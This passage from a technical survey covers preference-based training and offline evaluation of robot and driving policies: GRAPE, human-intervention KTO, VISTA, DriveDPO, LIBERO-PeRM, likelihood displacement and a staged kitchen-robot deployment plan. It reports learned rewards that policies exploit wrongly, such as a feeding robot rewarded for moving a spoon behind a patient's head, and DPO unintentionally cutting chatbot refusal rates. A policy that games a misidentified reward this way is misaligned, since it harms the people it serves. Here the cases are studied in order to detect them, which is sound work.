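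Liu substitutes a measure of how well the network predicts the path to a given chunk $a$. If $x_0$ is the starting noise and $u$ runs from 0 to 1, the path is $x_u=(1-u)x_0+ua$, and the correct velocity along it is $a-x_0$. The substitute for the log-probability is minus the average squared error at four points on the path:

$$\log\tilde p_\theta(a\mid s)=-\frac14\sum_{u}\left\|v_\theta(x_u,u,s)-(a-x_0)\right\|^2$$

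Suppose an action is a single number, 1.0, and the noise is 0.2, so the correct velocity is 0.8. If the policy predicts 0.7 and the reference policy predicts 0.5 at all four points, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, and the substitute log-ratio is 0.08. A positive value means the policy fits this action better than the reference policy, and DPO can use it in place of the real log-ratio. The substitute is only approximate because the factor that links the squared error to the likelihood varies with the action and the noise, but Liu absorbs it into the constant $\beta$.

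### GRAPE: ranking whole attempts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied preference training to OpenVLA. Their loss is the trajectory-level DPO loss that tool-using agents also use. The main new part is an automatic way to rank a robot's attempts:

1. The robot attempts each task five times.
2. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it.
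3. Other models locate the important objects, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage. One cost might be the distance between the gripper and the grape.
4. GRAPE scores every attempt and pairs the best with the worst.
5. The policy trains on these pairs, after which the robot can make new attempts for another round.

The score for an attempt $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau)=2\,I(\tau)+0.01\log\pi(\tau)+0.01\prod_i e^{-C_i}$$

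where $I$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\pi(\tau)$ is the policy's own probability of its actions, and $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$. The middle term favours attempts that the model finds natural, and it also favours short ones. With an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a 60-step attempt gets −2.1 from this term and a 100-step attempt gets −3.5.

The costs in the paper's examples are never negative, so the last term adds at most 0.01 and should barely matter. Yet Zhang and colleagues say the three terms contribute comparably, and leaving out the costs lowered the success rate in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%. Their code may combine the terms differently from the printed formula.

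The table gives success rates in per cent. The simulated tests covered familiar tasks as well as new objects, sizes and wordings. The real tests used 30 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| DPO on single steps | 33.7 | 39.3 |
| GRAPE | 43.1 | 50.3 |

On the real robot, GRAPE succeeded in 151 of 300 attempts and the SFT model in 97, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is surprising because the real-robot preference data contained only 30 trajectories, selected from 75 attempts. On familiar tasks, success rose from 45% to 67.5%. The gain was largest with unfamiliar objects, from 25% to 52.5%, and smallest on reworded instructions, from 45% to 50%.

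Developers can change the behaviour GRAPE trains by changing the costs. In separate real-robot tests, a version that emphasised safety cut the collision rate from 53% to 30%. A version that emphasised speed reduced the average attempt from 142 steps to 126, but its collision rate rose to 58%. The labels combine task success, costs written by a model and the policy's own confidence, and nobody compared attempts by hand in any of these experiments.

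### A test in which online training did better

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried GRAPE's loss on the same OpenVLA model and found that online PPO worked better. Their simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on a plate. They ranked trajectories using only a sparse reward, which gave 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. They ran each method with two random seeds, which is very few for reinforcement learning.

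Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for DPO's weaker performance. The sparse reward may not distinguish well between trajectories, and the fixed dataset may differ too much from the situations the trained policy encounters. They didn't test either hypothesis separately.

They then compared PPO with imitation in more detail, using three seeds. The imitation policy, trained on 16,000 demonstrations, succeeded 78% of the time under training conditions, compared with 94% for PPO. The gap was much larger when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose (34% against 80%) or when the object jumped to a new place during the attempt (29% against 75%). The PPO policy had learned to recover from failed grasps, while the imitation policy often carried on as if the grasp had succeeded. This is consistent with the idea that practice teaches a robot to correct its own mistakes, but the comparison doesn't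 show how well DPO would handle the same conditions.

The two papers' findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that GRAPE beat SFT and single-step DPO, but they didn't compare it with PPO. Liu and colleagues tested GRAPE's loss without most of its ranking method and found that PPO did better.

That omission could explain much of the difference. In GRAPE's own simulated tests, pairing a random success with a random failure gave a success rate of 34.6%, 5 points above SFT, whereas the full ranking gained almost 14 points. Sparse rewards also produce many ties. If a policy completes a task 10% of the time, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time, and the reward can then distinguish them only by whether the arm held the object.

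Fresh data is a weaker explanation for GRAPE's success. GRAPE scored 43.1% in simulation after a single round of training on attempts by the starting model. Two more rounds, each with new attempts, raised the score only to 44.9%, so the first batch produced nearly all of the improvement in that test.

PPO also trained on far more experience than GRAPE. It took about 400,000 simulated steps to overtake the imitation policy on new objects and tables. At five actions per second, the kitchen robot would need about 22 hours of movement to take that many steps, plus time to reset the table. GRAPE's 75 real attempts would amount to about 11,000 steps if they were as long as the SFT model's attempts in later tests. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of robot steps and use GRAPE's full ranking.

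### Learning from the moments when people take over

GRAPE's loss assumes that both attempts in a pair start from the same state. One command can reset a simulator to that state, but a real kitchen is harder to reset. Someone can put a bowl back in roughly the same place, but the sponge may now be wet and a fork may have moved. Comparing two actions from the middle of an attempt is harder still, because someone would have to recreate the robot arm's exact grip on a half-lifted glass.

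In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a robot policy without preference pairs. A person watches the robot work and takes control when it has trouble. The method labels the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable, and the person's corrections and the robot's other actions as desirable. It then trains the policy with a version of KTO, the loss for separate good and bad examples.

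It also corrects for the difference between action tokens and words. For each recorded action $i$ in a training batch, it measures the distance $l_i$ between that action and the one the policy would take now. It then sets the weights for good and bad actions to

$$\lambda_{\text{good}}=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_{\text{bad}}=e^{-\beta_U w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}$$

Suppose both constants are 5. A good action has a weight of 0.63 if the policy gets it badly wrong ($w_i=0.2$) and 0.10 if the policy nearly matches it ($w_i=0.02$). For bad actions, the same values of $w_i$ give weights of 0.37 and 0.90. Training therefore concentrates on corrections the robot hasn't learned and on mistakes it would still make.

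The table gives success rates in per cent. The simulated tests covered four tasks. The real task was to fit a square block onto a stick, with 20 attempts under familiar conditions and 60 with the stick moved, a different tablecloth or a different-coloured stick.

| Training | Simulation | Real task | Real task, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5 | 65 | 20 |
| Imitating old and new recordings | 39.0 | 65 | 15 |
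| GRAPE's loss | 41.5 | 75 | 35 |
| KTO | 43.5 | – | – |
| Action preference optimization | 48.0 | 85 | 47 |

The real task needed only 100 demonstrations and 20 recordings with interventions. Under familiar conditions, successes rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be luck. The evidence is better in the altered scenes, where successes rose from 12 to 28 in 60 attempts. GRAPE's loss again helped little in simulation, this time with pairs chosen by when the person intervened, so its strong results may depend heavily on how developers select the pairs.

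This method comes closest to learning from human preferences of the robot methods here, because a person decides when the robot's behaviour is unacceptable. But the operators stepped in to prevent failures, so their labels mainly reflect task success. If operators also took over when the robot was noisy or moved a knife too close to someone, the same training would discourage that behaviour too.

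The fixed window of ten actions is crude. The researchers recorded their real demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so the window covers half a second, and for the kitchen robot it would cover two seconds. If the arm laid a pan across the lower rack and the operator took over forty seconds later, training would penalise the last movements before the takeover and count laying down the pan as good. The method also isn't offline, because it collects new robot data in each round, with a person supervising every attempt.

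### Making pairs from existing recordings

*Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduces VISTA, which addresses the tendency of VLA models to sometimes make little use of the camera image. VISTA collects no new robot data. The researchers measured the problem by distorting the image and checking how much the model's action probabilities changed. In 100 attempts by OpenVLA, these probabilities changed more in successful attempts than in failed ones.

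VISTA first trains OpenVLA by ordinary SFT. A tracking program then follows points in each recording over the next eight frames and draws their paths onto the current image. The paths show which movement comes next, so the recorded actions are a correct answer for that image, and actions from another image are almost certainly wrong. DPO trains the model to prefer the matching actions. The robot won't have these paths when it is working, so a final round of SFT on plain images keeps the model's internal features close to those it learned with them.

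Average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, rose from 76.3% to 79.4% over 2,000 attempts. On another benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT, a version with continuous actions, completed an average of 4.02 out of five tasks in a row, up from 3.87. OpenVLA-OFT outputs actions directly and has no token probabilities for DPO to use, so the researchers ran DPO on the token-based model and transferred what it had learned through the final SFT stage.

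The gains are modest, but VISTA is strictly offline and needs only demonstrations. Its labels indicate only which actions belong to which image, not what humans prefer or whether the task succeeded. This kind of training can therefore improve how a robot uses its camera without teaching it anything about what its users want.

CrossVLA generates its preference pairs without human labels, from the starting model's own attempts with random noise added to the actions. It used about 200 pairs per LIBERO suite and collected no further data between rounds. Liu reports that DPO with the squared-error substitute raised π0.5 from a published average of 96.85% to 98.0%. But in Liu's own tests, π0.5 scored the same before and after DPO in all four suites (100%, 98%, 100% and 94%). The experiment shows that DPO can run on a flow-matching model without damaging it, but gives no evidence of an improvement.

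The results for OpenVLA look better, with average success rising from 62.75% to 73.2%. But Liu tested the starting model with one random seed and the trained model with three, and success varied with the seed. Another DPO-trained version scored 62% on one suite with the shared seed and 75% with the other two. On the shared seed alone, that version averaged 67.5%, a gain of about 5 points. Even the 73.2% is below OpenVLA's published average of 76.5%, a gap that Liu attributes to different settings for choosing actions. The substitute needs a test on tasks that π0.5 often fails, with the same seeds before and after training.

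### Choosing between paths for a car

A driving system can avoid the likelihood problem by choosing from a fixed list of paths. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups recorded human driving into a set of typical short paths. Its network gives each path a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so DPO can use exact values.

The method is meant to correct a weakness of imitation. Suppose a human driver stops one metre behind a lorry. One candidate path stops 1.5 metres earlier, and another continues 1.5 metres further and hits the lorry. A squared error penalises both equally because they are the same distance from the human path.

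DriveDPO therefore simulates each candidate in the recorded scene and gives it a safety score:

$$\text{score}=N\times D\times\frac{5P+5T+2C}{12}$$

Here $N$ measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, $D$ whether it stays on the road, $P$ its progress, $T$ its margin before a possible collision, and $C$ comfort. If progress is 0.8 and every other term is 1, the score is 0.92. $N$ and $D$ multiply the rest, so a path that causes a crash can score 0 however comfortable it is.

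The network first learns to favour paths that are safe and close to the human one. It then samples several paths from its current policy. The preferred path is the one that best combines safety with similarity to the human path. In one version, the rejected path is the unsafe one closest to the human path. In the lorry example, DPO would then train the network to prefer a safe stop over a collision that is hard to distinguish from it by imitation alone.

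DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving scenes, where human drivers score 94.8. The best earlier method based only on imitation scored 1.9 points lower than DriveDPO. But NAVSIM's score uses the same formula that supplied the training labels, so the result mainly shows that the network learned to satisfy that formula. If the formula leaves out something passengers care about, neither the training nor this test will detect it. The benchmark also scores one short path at a time, so it doesn't test how errors build up over a drive.

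The labels come from safety rules and similarity to human driving, not from people comparing paths directly. The system samples new paths as its policy changes, but no car has to drive them, because a simulator can estimate the result of a short path from a recorded scene. Doing the same for the kitchen robot would require simulating how a wet glass slips, which is much harder.

### Following one person's preferences

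A robot can complete a task without doing it the way its user wanted. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures task completion and adherence to preferences separately. It covers three kinds of preference: motion preferences, such as keeping away from part of the table; skill preferences, such as picking up a mug by its handle; and user profiles, which are less direct. For example, if a profile describes someone who likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

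A program gives each attempt a satisfaction label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and failed attempts count as 0. The table gives π0.5's average results, in per cent, before and after training on demonstrations that follow the preferences.

| Preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5 | 24.4 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| Skill | 100.0 | 25.0 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
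| User profile | 19.1 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 |

Before this training, the model almost always completed the motion and skill tasks but scored poorly on the preferences. A developer who measured only task success would have considered the skill tasks solved. The 25% for skill preferences could mean that a quarter of attempts were fully satisfactory or that every attempt earned a label of 1/4.

The trained model had mostly learned to follow preferences in familiar scenes. With the same tasks and preferences in new layouts, overall satisfaction fell from 82.5% to 28.4%. Satisfaction was also low, at 43%, when the instruction only implied the preference, for example by mentioning that a mug had just come out of the microwave. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations without preferences raised this to 70% but lowered success on motion preferences from 90% to 67%.

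These experiments used SFT on generated demonstrations, with no preference pairs and no new robot data between rounds. The researchers chose the preferences, and 15 people rated their plausibility at 8.35 out of 10 on average. The benchmark contains demonstrations of the same task in the same layout with and without a preference. These would make well-matched pairs for DPO, and a useful experiment would test whether contrasting them helps the model follow preferences in new layouts.

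In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) learn from real people's driving habits. They recorded 30 drivers in 20 simulated traffic scenarios and asked each about their driving history and usual reasons for driving. One network turns a driver's answers into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of their driving. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same driver and less similar otherwise. The driving model then receives the list made from a user's answers, along with the camera image and route.

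GRPO trains this model to adjust the speed and steering of a general driving policy. The reward for personal style measures how closely the model's action matches what that driver did in the same recorded situation, so this part needs no new driving. To teach the model to use the profiles, the researchers also give it the profile of a very different driver and change the target action to match. The printed formula for this change seems to invert the ratio. If the first driver's average throttle is 0.4 and the second's is 0.2, the formula doubles the first driver's throttle instead of halving it. The code may use the correct ratio.

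A second part of the training covers requests such as "I'm late for work". It rewards a combination of safety, efficiency and comfort, and a language model suggests how to weight them for each request. An aggressive style gives more weight to efficiency and has a higher preferred speed. Wang and colleagues report that the system adapted better to such instructions in simulated driving, and that people could recognise individual drivers' styles in its behaviour.

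The labels for personal style are people's driving actions rather than comparisons or measures of task success. They show how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. Someone who brakes late may want a gentler ride as a passenger, and the system could learn this only by asking them to compare rides.

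## Finding failures and judging the result before deployment

A low policy training loss, a reward model that ranks new clips correctly, and a good benchmark score do not guarantee the behaviour the judges wanted. Each can mislead in a known way, and developers can check for most of the warning signs before the robot moves.

### When preferred behaviour becomes less likely

Suppose DPO with $\beta=0.1$ leaves the preferred response in a pair with a log-ratio of −4 and the rejected one with −20. The margin is $0.1\times16=1.6$, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.184. Yet the preferred response is now only $e^{-4}\approx1/55$ as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the two responses began with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, they now have about 0.005 and almost zero, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.5 to more than 0.99.

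Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to responses with the same meaning and catastrophic if it moves to responses with the opposite meaning. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" gained the most. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most.

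Their explanation starts from the list of numbers that a model stores for each word. Training on a pair pushes the model's internal state towards the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list, and any word whose list points that way becomes more likely. Suppose a single number measured agreement, with the preferred word "No" at $-1$ and the rejected word "Never" at $-2$. The difference is then $-1-(-2)=+1$, which points towards agreement. The table shows one large update.

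| Word | Agreement | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the most likely answer is "Yes".

The same thing happened in a realistic safety test, where Razin and colleagues trained two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO instead cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

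The remedy that worked best was to remove pairs whose two responses look alike to the model. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and rejected responses, the similarity score is

$$H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Counting how many characters the two responses shared did not identify the harmful pairs.

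Researchers still disagree about the causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several others, including the starting model, limited capacity and a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely. It also notes that DPO tends to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and the displaced probability can easily go to a wrong one.

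Changing the loss can reduce how often preferred responses keep losing probability during training. In a test on summaries, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred responses that had become less likely in the first pass through the data. In the second pass, 99.99% of them became even less likely under DPO, compared with 10.91% under a new loss called SquaredPO. This result doesn't show that the model's answers improved. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Li (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO and found none reliably better than the original.

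Developers can detect displacement by plotting the log-ratios of preferred and rejected behaviour separately instead of only their difference. They should include held-out pairs, because *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement there as well. If the log-ratio of preferred behaviour falls, they should sample from the policy to see what has replaced that behaviour. For a robot, the drop may be hard to see in single actions. A log-ratio of −4 over a 25-action clip averages −0.16 per action, which makes each action only about 15% less likely. The kitchen robot's makers should add up the log-ratios over whole clips.

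### When the reward model learns the wrong cause

A reward model can predict the judges' choices from a feature that is only correlated with success. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

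| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recording showed the spoon in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to give higher scores for smaller position values instead of smaller distances from the mouth. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth would score −10, one at the mouth 0, and one 10 centimetres behind it +10. This rule ranks nearly all the recordings correctly, but it rewards a robot for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

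Higher validation accuracy did not guarantee a better policy, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, helped a great deal. When information about the food, a relevant input, was hidden, the feeding policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

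Tien and colleagues trained their policies online, where a policy can move far from the recorded behavior as it maximizes reward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) also trained online in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, and found that results on small grid tasks depended mostly on how often a training run settled on the wrong goal. Offline methods that stay near the data should avoid some of these failures, since no recording shows a spoon behind the head, but they can't avoid the problem when the recordings contain the misleading choice.

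*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with offline policy training. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during reward training, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models working from camera images ranked pairs correctly.

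| Task | One task, same colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks together, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% is far below chance, so the model had learned colour almost perfectly. Training on four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the others. Adding a reason, such as "the cube is larger", helped more. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. The reward model is then trained so that the part of each clip's representation along that direction accounts for the preference and the rest scores both clips alike. Rewards learned this way also led to more successful policies than the standard ones. However, a program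 supplied every reason, and people's reasons would be less consistent.

Not every label needs a reason. In a test with exact positions as input, accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 54% for a standard model, 78% with reasons on a quarter of the pairs, and 82% with reasons on all of them. The kitchen robot's makers could ask for reasons on 50 of their 200 comparisons.

They can also run the swap test themselves. If the old control program mostly ran at night, the reward model may have learned to give daylight clips higher scores. Brightening or darkening a clip should leave its score nearly unchanged. A few dozen new pairs showing a clumsy movement in daylight and a skilful one at night would be a stronger check than hundreds of ordinary held-out pairs.

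### When the output is invalid

A policy may also produce output that isn't a usable action. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to adjust a loudspeaker in response to requests such as "make it warmer". The model had to answer with two numbers between −6 and 6, in square brackets. They used about 90,000 listener responses to map which settings people liked. For DPO, they paired better settings with worse ones. For GRPO, the online method, they gave invalid answers the lowest possible reward, −1. The table gives the percentage of valid answers to an unfamiliar kind of request.

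| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 10 | 94 | 100 |

Stylianou and colleagues suspect that DPO raised the probability of malformed answers because the dataset contained no examples that would lower it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and their description of how they built the pairs doesn't rule out malformed answers among the rejected ones. The zeros in the $\beta=0$ row may describe the untrained models, because the printed DPO loss is then a constant 0.693 and can't train anything. The researchers measured untrained models only with a more detailed prompt, so some of the other failures could come from never learning the format rather than forgetting it.

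Running DPO after GRPO raised the 1.5B model's best score from 0.53 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is the setting listeners liked most, and kept every answer valid. But DPO lowered the score in three of the five configurations tested, and in another it cut valid answers from 100% to 78%.

Developers shouldn't rely on training alone to prevent invalid or unsafe actions. Software can restrict a language model to valid formats, a restriction Stylianou and colleagues deliberately left out, and a separate controller can cap a robot's speed, force and joint angles. Developers should still count how often the policy hits these limits, because even if 99.9% of actions were valid, 26% of the kitchen robot's 300-action episodes would contain at least one invalid action.

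### High scores without the preferences

Other agents have done well on useless rewards, as the hopping robot did on a constant one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on useless rewards: zero for every action, a random number, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Some of the agents trained on these useless rewards did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

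The explanation combines pessimism with how people collect data. Recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. A pessimistic algorithm avoids states that the data doesn't cover, including those after a fall. Its surest way to stay within the data is to keep hopping, whatever reward it is trained on. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. If the kitchen operators had stopped recording whenever a glass broke, a policy trained with no reward might learn to handle glasses carefully.

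The effect was strong on several hopping and walking datasets, and on recordings of experts, where every way of staying within the data is a good one. It was weak on replay data, which shows many ways to stay upright. It also disappeared on most data from a running robot whose episodes all last 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues propose measuring it as

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left(\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\right)}$$

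where $\hat J^*$ is the best achievable score and each $J$ is the score with one of the useless rewards. If the best score is 100 and the worst useless reward gives 60, the result is 2.5. If it gives 10, the result is 1.1, so the reward matters much more.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses a similar measure, the share of performance lost without a meaningful reward. The loss was 86% on the medium maze and at most 1.2% on five hopping datasets. The small losses on hopping weaken much of the evidence from walking and hopping robots, where Preference Transformer came within a point of the true reward.

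*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced LiRE, therefore built new datasets from robot-arm practice. With 500 comparisons, success averaged over eight tasks was 40% for a standard reward model, 41% for Preference Transformer, 75% for LiRE and 86% for the true reward. Here the choice of method clearly matters. But robot-arm tasks aren't automatically a fair test. On a different set of recordings from the same simulator, Li and colleagues found that useless rewards often worked about as well as imitation, or better. Each dataset needs its own controls:

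| Control | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give every action the same reward | The recordings and the algorithm explain the result |
| Shuffle the labels among the same pairs | The answers added nothing to the choice of clips |
| Reverse every label | The policy is insensitive to what people prefer |
| Imitate the labelled clips and ignore the labels | Copying is enough |

Methods without a reward model can use the last three. Shuffling 200 labels once leaves about 100 correct, give or take 7, so developers should repeat the shuffle several times. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) instead flips 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels to test robustness to mistakes. Even at 40%, most labels are still correct, so a policy that still performs well may be robust or may never have needed the labels.

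Running control policies on a real robot could be dangerous, so the kitchen robot's makers could first compare the movements the policies choose in recorded states. If the policy trained on real labels and the one trained on shuffled labels choose almost the same movements, the 200 preference comparisons have had little effect on the policy's behavior.

The survival instinct can also be useful. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed about as well as the best specialised methods, except on tasks that involved moving in circles. Deleting the recordings in which the arm swings a knife near someone is an easy precaution, whatever other precautions the makers take.

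### Estimating performance without acting

**Held-out preference accuracy** is the easiest thing to measure. The makers could set aside 40 of their 200 pairs, choosing whole episodes so that clips from one recording don't appear in both the training and held-out sets. If the reward model gets 36 right, its true accuracy is probably between 77% and 96%. Low accuracy is a good reason to stop, but high accuracy is little help in identifying the best policy, as both the feeding robot and the earlier experiments with language models showed.

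**Importance weighting** estimates how a new policy $\pi$ would have done by giving more weight to recordings that it would have been likely to produce. With $N$ recordings, behaviour policy $\mu$ and total reward $R_i$ for recording $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)R_i$$

This is correct on average if the recordings cover everything the new policy does, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$. Suppose each state offers two actions. The behaviour policy picks each half the time, and the new policy picks the better one 80% of the time. A step's ratio is then 1.6 or 0.4, and its average square is $(1.6^2+0.4^2)/2=1.36$. The average square of the full weight is $1.36^T$. Dividing the number of recordings by $1.36^T$ gives a rough effective sample size.

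| Steps | Variance of the weight | Effective sample from 1,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 46 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | 0.0002 |

At 50 steps, a typical recording has a weight of about 0.00001, while one with the better action at every step would have a weight of 16 billion. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether such a recording exists. Even a policy that picks the better action only 60% of the time would give an effective sample size below one over the kitchen robot's 300 steps.

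It helps to weight each reward only by the actions that came before it and to cap the weights, though capping introduces bias. The makers would also have to estimate $\mu$, because nobody knows how likely a human operator was to make a given movement. Overstating that probability by 2% at each step would shrink a 50-step weight by almost two thirds. Importance weighting is therefore best suited to short decisions, such as which of a few tools an agent should call next.

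**Fitted Q evaluation** trains a network to predict the long-run reward of one fixed policy. For each recorded step, the target is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a value function to predict each step's reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. If the reward is 0.1 and the next action has a predicted value of 0.5, the target with $\gamma=0.99$ is 0.595. After many updates, the policy's estimated score is the average predicted value at the start of an episode. The method can handle long tasks because it doesn't multiply long chains of probability ratios. But the policy's next action may not appear in the data, so the method may have to guess its value, which IQL avoids. Small errors at each step can also add up and reverse the ranking of two similar policies.

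**Learned simulators** predict the next state after each action, so developers can run the whole policy inside them and inspect the results. But if 1% of simulated steps contain an impossible event, such as a plate passing through the rack, 39% of 50-step runs and 95% of 300-step runs will contain at least one. Developers can test a simulator by feeding it the actions from held-out recordings and counting the steps before its predictions diverge from what happened. Short runs from many recorded states are more trustworthy than one long run, though they miss delayed problems such as the badly placed pan.

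All three estimates of long-run performance usually rely on the learned reward, a serious limitation because that reward can rank policies in the wrong order. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues' learned reward gave the policy trained on it 277 points and the policy trained on the true reward 124, but their true scores were −27 and 129. The learned reward also reversed the order in the other two tasks, so even a perfect estimate of it would have favored the worse policy in all three. Developers should also estimate outcomes they can define independently of the learned reward, such as broken glasses or collisions.

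Developers can also test the evaluator on policies whose real performance is known. The kitchen robot's makers could estimate the old control program's score from the operators' recordings alone, then compare the estimate with the program's actual score. If they have five older policies with known success rates, they could also check whether the evaluator ranks all five correctly, which would happen by chance only once in 120 tries. They shouldn't use an evaluator that fails this test to choose which policy controls the arm.

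### Choosing when to stop training

Published offline results often depend on online testing. Researchers train the policy without interacting with the environment, but then run many saved versions of it, called checkpoints, in the simulator and report the best result, as Hejna and colleagues did. If ten checkpoints each succeed half the time and are tested for 20 episodes each, the best will appear to succeed about 67% of the time by chance. Testing them on a real robot would also take 200 episodes.

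Two fairer rules are to average results over the last five policies, as LiRE's tests did, or always to evaluate the final one, as Li and colleagues did. The kitchen robot's makers should choose the number of updates in advance or use a validated offline estimate to choose it. If they test several checkpoints on the robot, they need fresh episodes to evaluate the one they select.

### A first, limited deployment

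No offline check can show how the policy behaves in states that only its own mistakes produce. The makers therefore need to introduce it gradually, with conditions for moving on that they write down beforehand:

1. **Pass the offline checks.** Compare the policy with its shuffled-label controls and an imitation policy, run the swap tests, and look at what it does in the recorded states where it differs most from the operators. Freeze one checkpoint.
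2. **Let it propose without acting.** An operator clears the table while the policy suggests movements that the arm doesn't carry out. People review the largest disagreements. This covers only the operator's states, so success here is necessary but not sufficient.
3. **Run it with little at stake.** Use plastic dishes and no knives, at low speed, with hard limits on force and a person at the stop button. Start some episodes from awkward positions, such as a fork already on the floor, to see whether the robot recovers.
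4. **Compare it with the alternative.** Alternate at random between the new policy and the imitation policy in one real kitchen. Record breakages and interventions, and have people compare videos without knowing which policy made them.
5. **Expand slowly.** Add one kind of object or one kitchen at a time, and return to the previous stage after any serious failure. The new recordings can supply comparisons for the next round of training.

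The video comparisons in stage 4 matter because success rates discard information. Two policies may each clear 18 of 20 tables, while one repeatedly bangs the plates. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) instead compares agents by preferences over their recorded trajectories, and reports more reliable and sensitive results from the same logs. This method needs recordings of each agent in action, so it can't replace the earlier stages.

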